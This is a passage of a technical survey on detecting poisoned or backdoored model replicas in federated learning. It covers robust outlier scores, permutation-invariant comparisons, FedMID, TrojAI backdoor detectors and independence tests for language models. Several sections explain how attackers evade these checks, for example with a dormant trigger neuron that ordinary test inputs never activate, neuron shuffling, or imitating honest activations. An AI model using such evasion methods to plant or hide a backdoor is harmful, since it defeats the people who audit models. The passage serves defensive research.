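The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and $1/0.6745 = 1.4826$.

Here is an invented example with ten replicas from a shared start. Their distances, as fractions of the weight norm, are

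0.020, 0.020, 0.021, 0.021, 0.022, 0.022, 0.022, 0.023, 0.024, 0.041

The median distance is 0.022. The deviations from it are 0.002, 0.002, 0.001, 0.001, 0, 0, 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.019, and their median is 0.001. The last replica scores $0.019/0.0014826 \approx 12.8$, and the next highest scores 1.3. The last replica would have passed a limit of 5% of the weight norm, but it clearly stands out from the honest replicas.

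The mean and standard deviation work badly here because the outlier inflates both. They give the last replica a score of 2.94. No member of a group of ten can be more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags scores above 3 would never flag a replica. Some defences, including *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, measure the distance from the median instead but still divide by the standard deviation. This gives the last replica a score of 3.2. If nine replicas are close together and the tenth moves farther away, its score levels off near 3.33.

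The MAD score becomes less effective as the number of attackers grows, and it fails when they make up half of the group. If the last four replicas were all attackers at a distance of 0.041, each would score 6.4. With five attackers at that distance, the median would lie halfway between the two groups, and each attacker would score only 0.67.

The median is stable while attackers are a minority, but attackers can stretch the interquartile range, the gap between the first and third quartiles, once they exceed a quarter of the group. *Defending the Edge* (2025) overstates the range's stability when it describes both as stable against a minority of attackers. *FedSurrogate* flags values above the third quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. In the example with one outlier, the limit would be about 0.025 and the rule would catch it. With four attackers at 0.041, the limit would rise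 to 0.071 and all four would pass. *FedSurrogate* applies its rule only to participants that have already passed a clustering test, which should reduce the share of attackers among them.

If most replicas are exactly the same distance from the rest, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined. This could happen when participants repeat the same computation on identical hardware. Subramanian and colleagues give a feature a score of zero in this case, so if nine replicas were identical and one had been altered, the feature would contribute no evidence against the altered one. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) switches to the standard deviation, which would give the altered replica a score of 3.33 no matter how far away it was. It might be better to set a minimum spread based on the hardware noise in repeated honest runs.

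*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) looks for altered training labels by flagging any MAD score above 2, on the grounds that such a point has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. But in a normal distribution, about 5% of ordinary values are more than 2 standard deviations from the mean. Only unusually large distances count against a replica, so the false alarm rate would be about 2.3%. Ten honest participants would still cause about 230 false alarms over 1,000 rounds. If the server checks 20 independent layers and flags a replica when any layer scores above 2, an honest replica has a 37% chance of being flagged in each round.

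Honest participants' distances may not follow a normal distribution. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* avoids assuming that they do by running the system with only honest participants and setting the threshold so that a chosen small share of their scores exceeds it. The same approach would work for weight distances if the trial runs resemble the real federation.

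**Which rounds to include.** With only ten replicas, the MAD is a rough estimate. *FedLNS* gets more values by computing the median and MAD from a stored history of participants. However, the spread among honest models changes during training. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) reports that the range of its scores varied so much between rounds that a fixed limit could let every participant through, so it rescales the scores in each round. An attacker could also try to shift a stored history gradually. Subramanian and colleagues guard against this by adding participants to the history only after rounds that looked normal, and only if their suspicion scores are at or below the median.

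None of these adjustments helps if honest replicas really are far apart. If the participants in the ten-replica example had more varied data, and the MAD were 0.005 as a result, the replica at 0.041 would score 2.6 instead of 12.8. Non-IID data can therefore hide an attack even if the attacker does nothing to conceal it.

### The distance between unrelated models

The server can compare a replica's distance with the distance between two unrelated models, instead of comparing the replica with its neighbours. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a reference distance of this kind to let people prove that they had trained a model themselves. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, and a verifier repeats some stretches of training and checks that the results are close to the saved weights.

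To define "close", they used the reference distance $d_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This is the average distance between two models with the same architecture, trained to completion on the same data, but with different initial weights and a different order of training batches. Dividing by it gives

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{d_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

A value near 1 means that two models are about as far apart as if two people had trained them separately.

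| Network and data | Euclidean reference distance | Cosine reference distance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 0.847 |

These are raw distances, so they include differences in neuron order.

A value near 1 doesn't prove that two models started from different weights. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues retrained their ResNet-20 from the same initial weights with the same batches in the same order, so that only hardware and software noise differed. The two versions were 0.001 of the reference distance apart after one step and 0.955 apart after the full 200 epochs. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations reduced the 200-epoch distance to 0.569. The reference distance can therefore separate related from unrelated models after a short stretch of training, but much less reliably after a long one.

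Nor can a server take the value from a paper and use it on its own models. Ito and colleagues also trained ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, and the raw distance between them was ten times as large:

| | Jia, Yaghini and colleagues | Ito and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 | ResNet20 at 16 times the usual width |
| Training | 200 epochs, batches of 128 | Up to 100 epochs, batches of 512 |
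| Raw distance | 71.4 | 710.8 |

Making a network 16 times as wide gives most of its layers 256 times as many weights. If the typical difference per weight stayed the same, the distance would be 16 times as large. The training also differed, so width may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a server that used 71.4 to judge the wide networks would rate two ordinary models as ten times farther apart than unrelated ones.

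Relative distances may transfer better. When two weight vectors have the same norm, the distance between them divided by that norm is $\sqrt{2\,d_C}$, where $d_C$ is their cosine distance. The cosine values above give 1.29 for the ResNet-20 and 1.30 for the ResNet-50, although the Euclidean distances are 71 and 58. Unrelated weights that average zero would give 1.41. Trained networks may be slightly closer because some of their weights start out similar, such as batch-normalisation gains, which usually all begin at 1.

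Two networks are weak evidence for a general rule, so the server should still train its own reference models with the participants' architecture and training recipe. The recipe affects the distance even after normalisation and matching. Pittorino and colleagues found that networks in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, were closer to one another than networks in sharp regions. Some training algorithms reach flatter regions than others, so the reference distance depends on the algorithm used.

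### Unrelated, or just unusual?

The reference distance shows whether a replica is as far away as an unrelated model, while the MAD score shows whether it is farther away than training noise would explain.

Suppose the last of the ten replicas is an honest one with an independent initialisation, instead of the tampered one at 0.041. A realistic raw distance for it is 1.3 times the weight norm. If matching removes 7% of this, as it did for the ResNet20s that Ito and colleagues tested, the distance falls to 1.209. The median and MAD of the group stay the same, so the replica's score is $(1.209 - 0.022)/0.0014826$, or about 800. Without matching, the score would be 862.

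| Replica | Distance ÷ weight norm | Distance ÷ matched reference distance | MAD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest replica, shared start | 0.022 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Tampered replica, shared start | 0.041 | 0.03 | 12.8 |
| Honest replica, independent initialisation | 1.209 | 1.00 | about 800 |

The honest newcomer scores more than 60 times as high as the tampered replica, so no threshold on the MAD score can accept the newcomer and reject the tampered replica. The reference distance suggests that the newcomer may have been trained separately, since its distance is what we would expect in that case. But an attacker could also submit a separately trained model, so the server needs other evidence of a replica's origin.

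The MAD score doesn't solve the earlier problem of detecting tampering when all ten replicas have independent initialisations. For the matched ResNet20s, the standard deviation between trials was 1.9% of the distance. If the distances for honest replicas varied by a similar proportion around 1.2, an attacker who moved the weights at right angles to the existing differences could change them by about 45% of their norm before scoring 3.5. In the shared-start example, a replica stood out at a distance of 4.1%.

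### Match the yardstick too

The table above uses a matched reference distance of 1.209. If the server had instead divided the matched distances by the raw, unmatched value of 1.3, the independent replica would have scored 0.93, and the server might have wrongly taken this as a sign that it was related to the others.

It would arise even if matching found nothing real, because picking the best of many neuron orders brings even random networks slightly closer. The size of this effect has a limit. Suppose the weights of two networks come independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, so that the total similarity for any one order is zero on average. If there are $N$ possible orders and $P$ weights, a standard bound on the largest of $N$ normal variables shows that matching reduces the expected squared distance by at most a fraction

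$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{P}}$$

The small networks that Ito and colleagues trained have three hidden layers of 512 neurons, so $N = (512!)^3$ and $P$ is about 932,000. The fraction is 0.13, so chance could reduce the distance by up to 6.8%. Matching reduced it by 17.9% and 20.3%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain most of the reduction. This calculation is only a guide, because trained weights are not independent and do not all vary equally. In wider networks, the number of weights grows faster than $\ln N$, so chance has a smaller effect.

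The server should match its reference models with the same algorithm it uses on the replicas. It should also make the same number of attempts for each pair, because the smallest of five distances will usually be lower than the distance from a single run. It should compute the distances used to estimate the honest spread in the same way.

*A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (2024) recommends reporting the aligned distance together with the smallest number of pairwise swaps that would produce the aligning permutation. If two replicas are 0.02 apart after alignment, the distance alone does not show whether alignment took no swaps or 500, and 500 could mean that one is a copy of the other with its neurons shuffled. A few swaps mean little, though, because swapping nearly interchangeable neurons barely changes the distance.

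## What can be compared that does not depend on neuron order?

Without first matching neurons, a server can compare quantities that don't change when neurons are reordered, such as the distances between a network's responses to different inputs or the singular values of its weight matrices. However, most of these quantities also stay the same under some changes that alter what the network does.

### Distances between inputs

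Suppose a server runs two inputs through a network and records one hidden layer's activations as the vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$. Reordering the layer's neurons turns these into $Pz_1$ and $Pz_2$, and

$$\lVert Pz_1 - Pz_2 \rVert = \lVert P(z_1 - z_2) \rVert = \lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert$$

because the squared distance is a sum over neurons, and the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. With $M$ inputs, the distances form an $M \times M$ table $S$. To compare replicas $i$ and $j$, the server takes the average difference between their tables:

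$$D(i,j) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{k_1,k_2} \big|\, S_i[k_1,k_2] - S_j[k_1,k_2] \,\big|$$

The rows and columns stand for inputs, which both replicas receive in the same order.

For the earlier two-neuron network and the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the three distances in the hidden layer are 3.16, 1 and 3. Swapping the neurons doesn't change them. Lowering the outgoing weight from 2 to 1 doesn't either, because that weight comes after the hidden layer. The edit changes only the output values, from 3, 2 and 5 to 3, 1 and 4, which gives $D = 0.44$. The server can therefore distinguish the harmful edit from the harmless swap, which scores zero in both layers, but only if it includes the output layer.

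Rotating, shifting or reflecting all the activations together also leaves the table unchanged. Reflection covers the sign flips that tanh neurons allow. Rescaling a ReLU neuron, however, changes the table. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the first distance from 3.16 to 30.02, although the network computes the same function. A server should therefore put neurons on a common scale before measuring activations, as it would before measuring weights. In a transformer, changes of basis inside attention heads have cancelled by the time the layer has added up the heads' contributions, so the server can avoid them by measuring after that step.

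### FedMID

Han and colleagues built their defence, FedMID, on these tables. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It draws $M$ inputs of random noise from a standard normal distribution, so it needs no real data.
2. It runs the noise through every replica. Batch-normalisation layers normally use a mean and variance stored during training, which would suit real images but not noise. FedMID uses the mean and variance of the noise batch instead, which keeps the activations closer to their usual range.
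3. It computes the distance table for every layer, including the final class scores, and then $D$ for every pair of replicas.
4. It takes the median of each replica's differences from the others in each layer. It then puts the layers on a common scale and averages them, as described in the previous section. Finally, it reverses the result and rescales it so that the most normal replica scores 1 and the least normal scores 0.
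5. It turns each score $s$ into a weight, $a = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + 0.5$, cut off at 0 and 1. Scores above about 0.62 give full weight and scores below about 0.38 give none. The more normal half of the replicas always get full weight.

The lowest score is always 0, so FedMID discards at least one replica per round even when everyone is honest. This had little effect on accuracy in a run without attackers. The global model was 74.0% accurate, compared with 75.1% for plain averaging, and accuracy varied by more than this 1.1-point difference over the last ten rounds.

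The main tests used 20 participants, four of them attackers, with moderately non-IID data. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked ten participants at random, and each participant trained a ResNet-18 for one epoch. The attackers created the backdoor by putting a small pattern in the corner of 50% or 80% of their images and changing the labels. The table gives the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 under four defences. Multi-Krum discards the updates that are farthest from the others in Euclidean distance. FedCPA multiplies each weight's change by the weight itself, ranks the parameters by the result and compares participants' rankings.

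| Setting | Plain averaging (%) | Multi-Krum (%) | FedCPA (%) | FedMID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.9 | 40.4 | 18.5 | 11.8 |
| *Little is Enough* attack | 52.0 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 11.9 |
| More uneven data | 56.9 | 54.4 | 32.4 | 22.0 |
| 10 local epochs instead of 1 | 42.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| 30 participants | 52.1 | 40.9 | 25.1 | 29.3 |

The lowest possible attack success rate is probably about 10%, since one CIFAR-10 image in ten already belongs to the target class. FedMID came close to that except when the data were very uneven or there were 30 participants. With 30 participants, the attack's success rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

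FedCPA compares parameters position by position, without matching neurons, yet it did as well as FedMID after ten local epochs. Reordering therefore can't have been a serious obstacle in that test, where every client started each round from the same global model. FedMID's advantage over Multi-Krum probably comes from something else, such as scaling each layer separately.

Han and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and trained their replicas to keep activations on noise close to the global model's. When these attackers tried to lower overall accuracy, it fell from 74.8% to 70.5% on CIFAR-10. They gave equal weight to the attack and to concealment, and a different balance might have made the attack stronger.

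### CKA, output distance and Zest

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities between inputs instead of distances. Let $Z$ be a layer's activations, with one row per neuron and one column per input, after subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs. The matrix $K = Z^\top Z$, called a Gram matrix, contains the dot product of every pair of columns. For networks $a$ and $b$,

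$$\mathrm{CKA}(a,b) = \frac{\langle K_a, K_b\rangle}{\lVert K_a\rVert\,\lVert K_b\rVert}$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1, and $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ can serve as a distance. Reordering the neurons does not change it, since $(PZ)^\top PZ = Z^\top P^\top P Z = Z^\top Z$, and the same holds for any rotation. Subtracting the averages removes shifts. A positive factor applied to the whole layer cancels in the fraction, but one applied to a single neuron does not. Scaling the second neuron of the two-neuron network by 10 gives a CKA of only 0.43 between the old and new hidden layers on the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), although the two networks compute the same function.

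Output distance compares the final answers directly:

$$d_{\mathrm{out}}(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert f_a(x_k) - f_b(x_k)\rVert$$

Here $f(x_k)$ is the vector of class probabilities for input $x_k$. This distance is zero for any two networks that compute the same function, whatever symmetry relates them. That is useful for transformers, where a full list of symmetries may not exist. If the server uses raw class scores instead of probabilities, adding the same amount to every score will change the distance.

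Zest also uses only outputs, but it measures which parts of an input each model relies on. For each reference input $x_k$, such as a photograph, the server hides random combinations of patches and records the model's outputs. It then fits a linear approximation,

$$f(x_k \text{ with mask } m) \approx A_k m + c_k$$

where $m$ has a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every hidden one. The coefficients in $A_k$ estimate how much each patch contributes. The server joins the coefficients for all the reference inputs into one vector per model and measures the distance between the vectors, for example with cosine distance. If both models receive the same masks, no change that preserves the function can affect the result. Suppose two classifiers label a photograph "horse", one because of the animal and the other because of the grass. Their output distance may be close to zero, but their Zest distance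 will be large. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues tested Zest and CKA against weight distance as ways to find backdoors.

### Quantities computed from the weights alone

Singular values need no inputs at all. If a layer's weight matrix is $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, with its singular values in $\Sigma$, reordering gives

$$P_\ell W P_{\ell-1}^\top = (P_\ell U)\,\Sigma\,(P_{\ell-1}V)^\top$$

The columns of $P_\ell U$ are still orthonormal, as are those of $P_{\ell-1}V$, so this is a singular value decomposition of the reordered matrix, with the same $\Sigma$.

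Singular values also give a lower limit on the aligned distance. Mirsky's inequality, a standard result about matrices, states that for any two matrices of the same size,

$$\sum_i \big(s_i(A) - s_i(B)\big)^2 \le \lVert A - B\rVert^2$$

when each list of singular values is in descending order. Every reordering of network $b$ has the same singular values, so the inequality holds for the best reordering too. Adding up the left-hand side over all layers and taking the square root therefore gives a distance that no matching can get below. Matching algorithms provide an upper limit, because they may miss the best order, so together the two methods put the true aligned distance within a range. For the two-neuron network with one outgoing weight lowered, the lower limit is 0.82 and the aligned distance is 1.

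Ito and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds have almost the same singular values in their hidden layers, even though their weights remain far apart after matching. Comparing singular values could therefore remove most of the gap between honest replicas with independent initialisations. This would help a detector only if poisoning changes the singular values enough to notice.

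The server can also compute the norm of each neuron's incoming weights and sort the norms. Reordering the previous layer only rearranges the numbers inside each norm, and sorting removes the order of the neurons themselves. Rescaling still changes the norms, and if the server first scales every neuron's incoming weights to norm 1, all the norms are equal and can't distinguish the models. With a single hidden layer, the server can use the product $\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert$ of the incoming and outgoing norms, which rescaling doesn't change. The products for the two-neuron network are 3 and 2, however its neurons are ordered or scaled. Lowering the outgoing weight changes them to 3 and 1.

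### Detectors from the TrojAI programme

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran TrojAI, a research programme on finding hidden backdoors. Teams received models labelled clean or poisoned and used them to build detectors, which NIST tested on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 for guessing).

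One team computed singular values and simple statistics, such as the mean, maximum and norm, for each layer's weights, then trained standard classifiers on these features. The AUC was at least 0.95 on five of seven sets of models, and those five covered malware detection, language and reinforcement learning. It was 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 for a third set of malware detectors. A convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional block, and its singular values depend on how the team flattens that block into a matrix, so the team must flatten the weights the same way for every model.

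Another team built a neural network that takes weights as input and gives the same answer whatever the order of their rows and columns. Its layers combine each entry of a weight matrix $X$ with quantities that move along with the entries, such as row averages, column averages and the product $XX^\top X$. If the rows are reordered by $P$ and the columns by $Q$, the product becomes

$$(PXQ^\top)(QX^\top P^\top)(PXQ^\top) = P\,(XX^\top X)\,Q^\top$$

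so it is reordered in exactly the same way as $X$. Averaging over all the entries at the end removes the order.

This detector had an AUC of 0.80 on a set of models that look for malware in PDF files. A version that used only histograms of the weights and singular values had an AUC of 0.67 on the same set, so the raw weights added useful information. However, the detector that used them needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the team's graphics processor to handle ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. The histogram version's AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 across five sets of models. The team acknowledged that its order-independent detectors were often not among the best, and suggested that this may be because they also ignored the order of the layers.

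The clearest test of what a detector gains and loses by ignoring neuron order used a much simpler method, logistic regression on the weights. In one version, the researchers first sorted all the numbers in each weight matrix, which removes any effect of neuron order but also discards each weight's position.

| Models | AUC, original order | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from random weights: MNIST, convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
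| Trained from random weights: CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Trained from random weights: CIFAR-100, ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained from random weights: traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI image classifiers: MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI image classifiers: ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI image classifiers: vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting improved detection from near chance to good for two of the four sets of models trained from random weights, but made it worse for the TrojAI classifiers. Most TrojAI models in these tests started from public pre-trained networks, so a given position has roughly the same role in every model, which would explain the difference. For a federated server, this suggests using order-independent features when replicas are initialised independently and keeping the original order when they start from the same weights.

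These detectors often failed on unfamiliar kinds of model. On one object-detection set, the basic version of the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.52, while the best detector from another team had 0.93. Reese and colleagues report that methods usually needed substantial rework for each new domain, and that weight analysis became less effective on large models. New triggers were less of a problem, at least in a test with 400 small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, where the sorted version reached an AUC of up to 0.99 when the trigger differed from the one in its training examples.

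To build such a detector, a server would have to train its own collection of clean and poisoned models, using the participants' architecture and task. But it could then check each replica separately, and the method would not depend on most participants being honest.

### Changes that these measurements miss

Two networks can have the same singular values and still give different outputs. Rotating the two-neuron network's incoming weights by 180 degrees changes them from $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(-3,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The singular values are still 3 and 1, but the output for the input (1, 1) falls from 5 to 0.

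Treating each layer separately causes a similar problem. A harmless reordering must move a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. If an attacker swaps the incoming weights but not the outgoing ones, the output for (1, 1) rises from 5 to 7, but each matrix keeps its singular values and sorted entries. The order-independent network from TrojAI would not detect the change either, because it lets the rows and columns of every matrix move independently. Multiplying each neuron's incoming norm by its outgoing norm would reveal the change, since the products go from 3 and 2 to 6 and 1.

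Activation and output measurements depend on the chosen inputs, and ordinary inputs may never activate a backdoor. Suppose the two-neuron network also has a spare neuron whose weights are all zero. An attacker gives it incoming weights $(1,1)$, a bias of −100 and an outgoing weight of 50. The neuron outputs zero unless the two inputs add up to more than 100. If all the server's test inputs lie between 0 and 1, the distance tables, CKA, output distance and Zest do not change, even though the weights have moved by about 112. In practice, training on poisoned data often also changes a network's responses to normal inputs. FedMID relies on these side effects because its noise inputs do not contain the trigger. The side effects may be smaller when attackers poison less than half of their data.

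Order-independent measurements also miss the attack described earlier, in which a participant trains honestly and then shuffles its neurons to spoil the average. A server that matches neurons can undo the shuffle, because matching gives it the permutation that restores their order. If the server uses only FedMID, CKA or singular values, it also needs to check that the neurons are in their expected positions.

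### Federated defences that compare behaviour

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses real test data and compares only the replicas' final outputs. The server runs 100 clean examples per class through each replica and records the cosine distance between every pair of output vectors in a table. It then measures how well these tables correlate between replicas. To find outliers, it calculates the ratio of each replica's isolation to that of its nearest neighbours. A ratio near 1 is normal, and the server initially removes replicas above 1.5. It then repeats the calculation, because several attackers with similar replicas can make one another look less isolated.

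The experiments had ten participants, up to four of them attackers, and used three image datasets and two text datasets. The attackers poisoned 20% of their images or 5% of their texts.

| Data split | Honest replicas wrongly flagged | Poisoned replicas missed |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.4% | 0% |
| Mildly non-IID | 1.6% | 0.6% |

At a false-positive rate of 1.6%, a server with ten honest participants would wrongly exclude one about every six rounds. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, the attackers kept their weight updates close to the honest average, and the method still found them without error. It's less clear whether the method would find attackers who imitated honest outputs instead. Zhang and colleagues argue that this would weaken the backdoor, but they did not test it.

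*FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against attacks on overall accuracy that needs one example per class, so a server with very little data could use it. The server takes each replica's internal representations of these examples, scales them to length 1 and computes their Gram matrix. With ten classes, the matrix has a norm of 3.16 if the representations are all at right angles, and 10 if they are identical. A large norm therefore means that the replica separates the classes poorly. Reordering neurons doesn't change the norm, for the same reason as with CKA.

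FedGraM removes the 30% of replicas with the largest norms. With 15% attackers and moderately non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the global model was 72.6% to 73.9% accurate under three attacks, compared with 48.8% to 57.5% for a defence that discards extreme values of each weight before averaging. But if five of the 50 participants in a round are attackers, removing 15 replicas excludes at least ten honest ones. FedGraM is also unlikely to catch a backdoored replica that separates the classes well on clean examples.

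*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) has participants check one another's replicas on their own data. The checks run in sealed hardware so that participants cannot extract private information from the replicas. The server groups the reports to limit the influence of dishonest ones. Rieger and colleagues report that the method correctly identified every poisoned and every honest replica in many tests, with both IID and non-IID data. However, it analyses the behaviour of individual neurons, so it may not tolerate reordering.

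All four defences were tested in federations where participants start each round from the same global model. The low error rates therefore do not show how well the defences would work on replicas with independent initialisations, which may behave less alike even when none is poisoned.

| Method | Data needed | Reported computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer weight matching | None | 33 seconds per pair of ResNet50s |
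| FedMID, by Han and colleagues | Random noise; 100 inputs worked about as well as 1,000 | Rounds 22% longer than with plain averaging, for 20 participants |
| Output tables, by Zhang and colleagues | 100 clean examples per class | 2 to 9 seconds per round for ten participants |
| FedGraM, by Wu and colleagues | One example per class | One pass of these examples through each replica |
| CrowdGuard, by Rieger and colleagues | Participants' own data, in sealed hardware | 29.5 seconds for a participant to check 20 replicas |

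These times come from different models and machines, so they can only be compared roughly. But methods based on behaviour should need less compute for large groups, because the server runs the inputs through each replica once and then compares small tables, whereas pairwise matching processes the full weights again for every pair.

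## How can a separate initialisation be told from tampering?

If a replica is still far from the others after matching and normalising, it may have started from its own random weights, or someone may have altered it. A server can test for a separate start because models that descend from the same weights usually keep traces of their common origin, even after long training. However, this test cannot establish whether a replica is poisoned, whichever origin it finds.

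### Why reordered copies are a fair comparison

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two trained models, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, began from separately drawn random weights. They treat the initial weights as the only source of randomness. The data, the batch order and every other choice are part of the learning algorithm $A$, which turns initial weights $\theta^0$ into a trained model $A(\theta^0)$. Two models can therefore be independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs. They are dependent if one is a fine-tuned version of the other or both descend from a common ancestor.

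The test compares $\theta_1$ with copies of itself whose neurons are in random orders. These copies are a fair comparison for the following reasons:

1. Standard initialisation draws the weights of every neuron in a hidden layer from the same distribution. The initial weights $\theta^0$ and a reordered version $\pi\theta^0$ are therefore equally likely.
2. Reordering a network reorders its gradient in the same way, and common training methods apply the same rule to every neuron. Training a reordered start therefore gives the reordered result, $A(\pi\theta^0) = \pi A(\theta^0)$. This property is called permutation equivariance.
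3. It follows that $\pi\theta_1$ is the model that the same training run would have produced from an equally likely start.
4. If $\theta_2$ is independent of $\theta_1$, it has no reason to be closer to $\theta_1$ than to a reordered copy.

The argument fails if training treats neurons differently according to their position, for example by giving each its own learning rate, or if the model uses the position-aware neurons described earlier. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, breaks the exact equality in step 2, but Zhu and colleagues prove that the test remains valid as long as dropout favours no position.

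### The permutation test

The server draws $T$ random orders $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ and measures the distance from each reordered copy of $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. Apart from random tie-breaking, the result is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies closer to } \theta_2 \text{ than } \theta_1 \text{ is}}{T+1}$$

This is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent. It reaches its minimum, $1/(T+1)$, when no copy is closer than the original. With 99 copies, the minimum is 0.01.

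The test also provides a baseline for the raw distance. Every reordered copy has the same norm as the original and the same numbers in each layer, so network size and layer size affect all the distances equally. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier research judged raw distance unreliable because some related models were farther apart than unrelated ones. They suggest that comparing the distance with those of the reordered copies corrects for this.

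The test can detect very small similarities. As a rough example, suppose two networks with a million weights each have equal norms and a cosine similarity of 0.01. The distance between them is 1.407 times the norm, compared with 1.414 for unrelated weights that average zero. A fixed threshold would probably miss this difference. But the cosine similarities of the reordered copies would typically have a standard deviation of only about 0.001, so the original's similarity would be about ten standard deviations above their mean.

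The test might detect a shared random start even after long training. When Jia, Yaghini and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 twice from the same initial weights with the same batches, the cosine distance between the results was 0.914 of the reference distance. That corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.24, compared with 0.17 for separately initialised networks. The gap of about 0.07 is far larger than the random variation of about 0.002 expected for a network with about 270,000 weights.

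Nobody appears to have run the permutation test on such a pair, though. The dependent models Zhu and colleagues tested all descended from a trained model, not just from the same random weights. Federated replicas also train on different batches, which would weaken the similarity. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) proposes another sign of a shared random start. A language model prefers particular tokens even before training, and the paper uses these preferences as a fingerprint because they depend on the random seed and remain detectable after training.

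### A faster test that uses the matching itself

A p-value of one in a million would take about a million reordered copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by matching the neurons of the two models and using the matching as evidence. If the models have a common origin and nobody has shuffled them, neuron 5 in one model should match neuron 5 in the other.

They test the feed-forward blocks of language models. In the Llama family, such a block computes

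$$D\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot Ux\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden neuron has two sets of incoming weights, a row of the gate matrix $G$ and a row of the up matrix $U$. The test works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every row of $U$ in one model and every row of $U$ in the other.
2. Find the best one-to-one matching $\pi$ by solving an assignment problem, as in weight matching.
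3. Measure how close the matching is to the original order with Spearman's rank correlation, where $h$ is the number of neurons: $$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$
4. Convert $r$ to a p-value using $t = r\sqrt{(h-2)/(1-r^2)}$ and a standard table for the $t$ distribution.

The correlation $r$ is 1 if every neuron matches its own position. For independent models, every matching is equally likely, so the server can compute the distribution of $r$ without generating any copies. If 30% of the neurons in a layer of 200 match their own positions and the rest match at random, $r$ is about 0.3 and the p-value is about 0.000008. A second version of the test matches activations instead of weights.

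The neurons of each block can be reordered separately, so if the models are independent, the p-values from different blocks are also independent. Fisher's method combines these p-values by adding up their logarithms. If each of 32 blocks gives an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value is about 0.00000002.

### Results on 21 language models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Six had been trained from scratch, and the others were fine-tuned versions of these. The models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are dependent. These are some of the p-values for comparisons with Llama 2 7B:

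| Other model | Related to Llama 2? | Permutation test, 99 copies | Matching of weights | Matching of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

All 69 dependent pairs gave similarly tiny p-values in the two matching tests. This includes pairs involving Llemma, whose further training used 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The p-values for the other 141 pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent models.

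Comparing outputs was much less reliable. Of Code Llama, Llama 1 and Amber, only Code Llama is related to Llama 2, yet its next-token predictions differed the most from Llama 2's. The functional distances described in the previous section therefore cannot replace a test of origin.

Two federated replicas may have the same architecture, task and training recipe, which could make them look related even if they started separately. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points between 100 million and 18 billion tokens of training. Across the permutation test and the two matching tests, the smallest of the 12 p-values was 0.06. This is reassuring, but the experiment involved only one pair of models.

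### When someone has reordered the neurons

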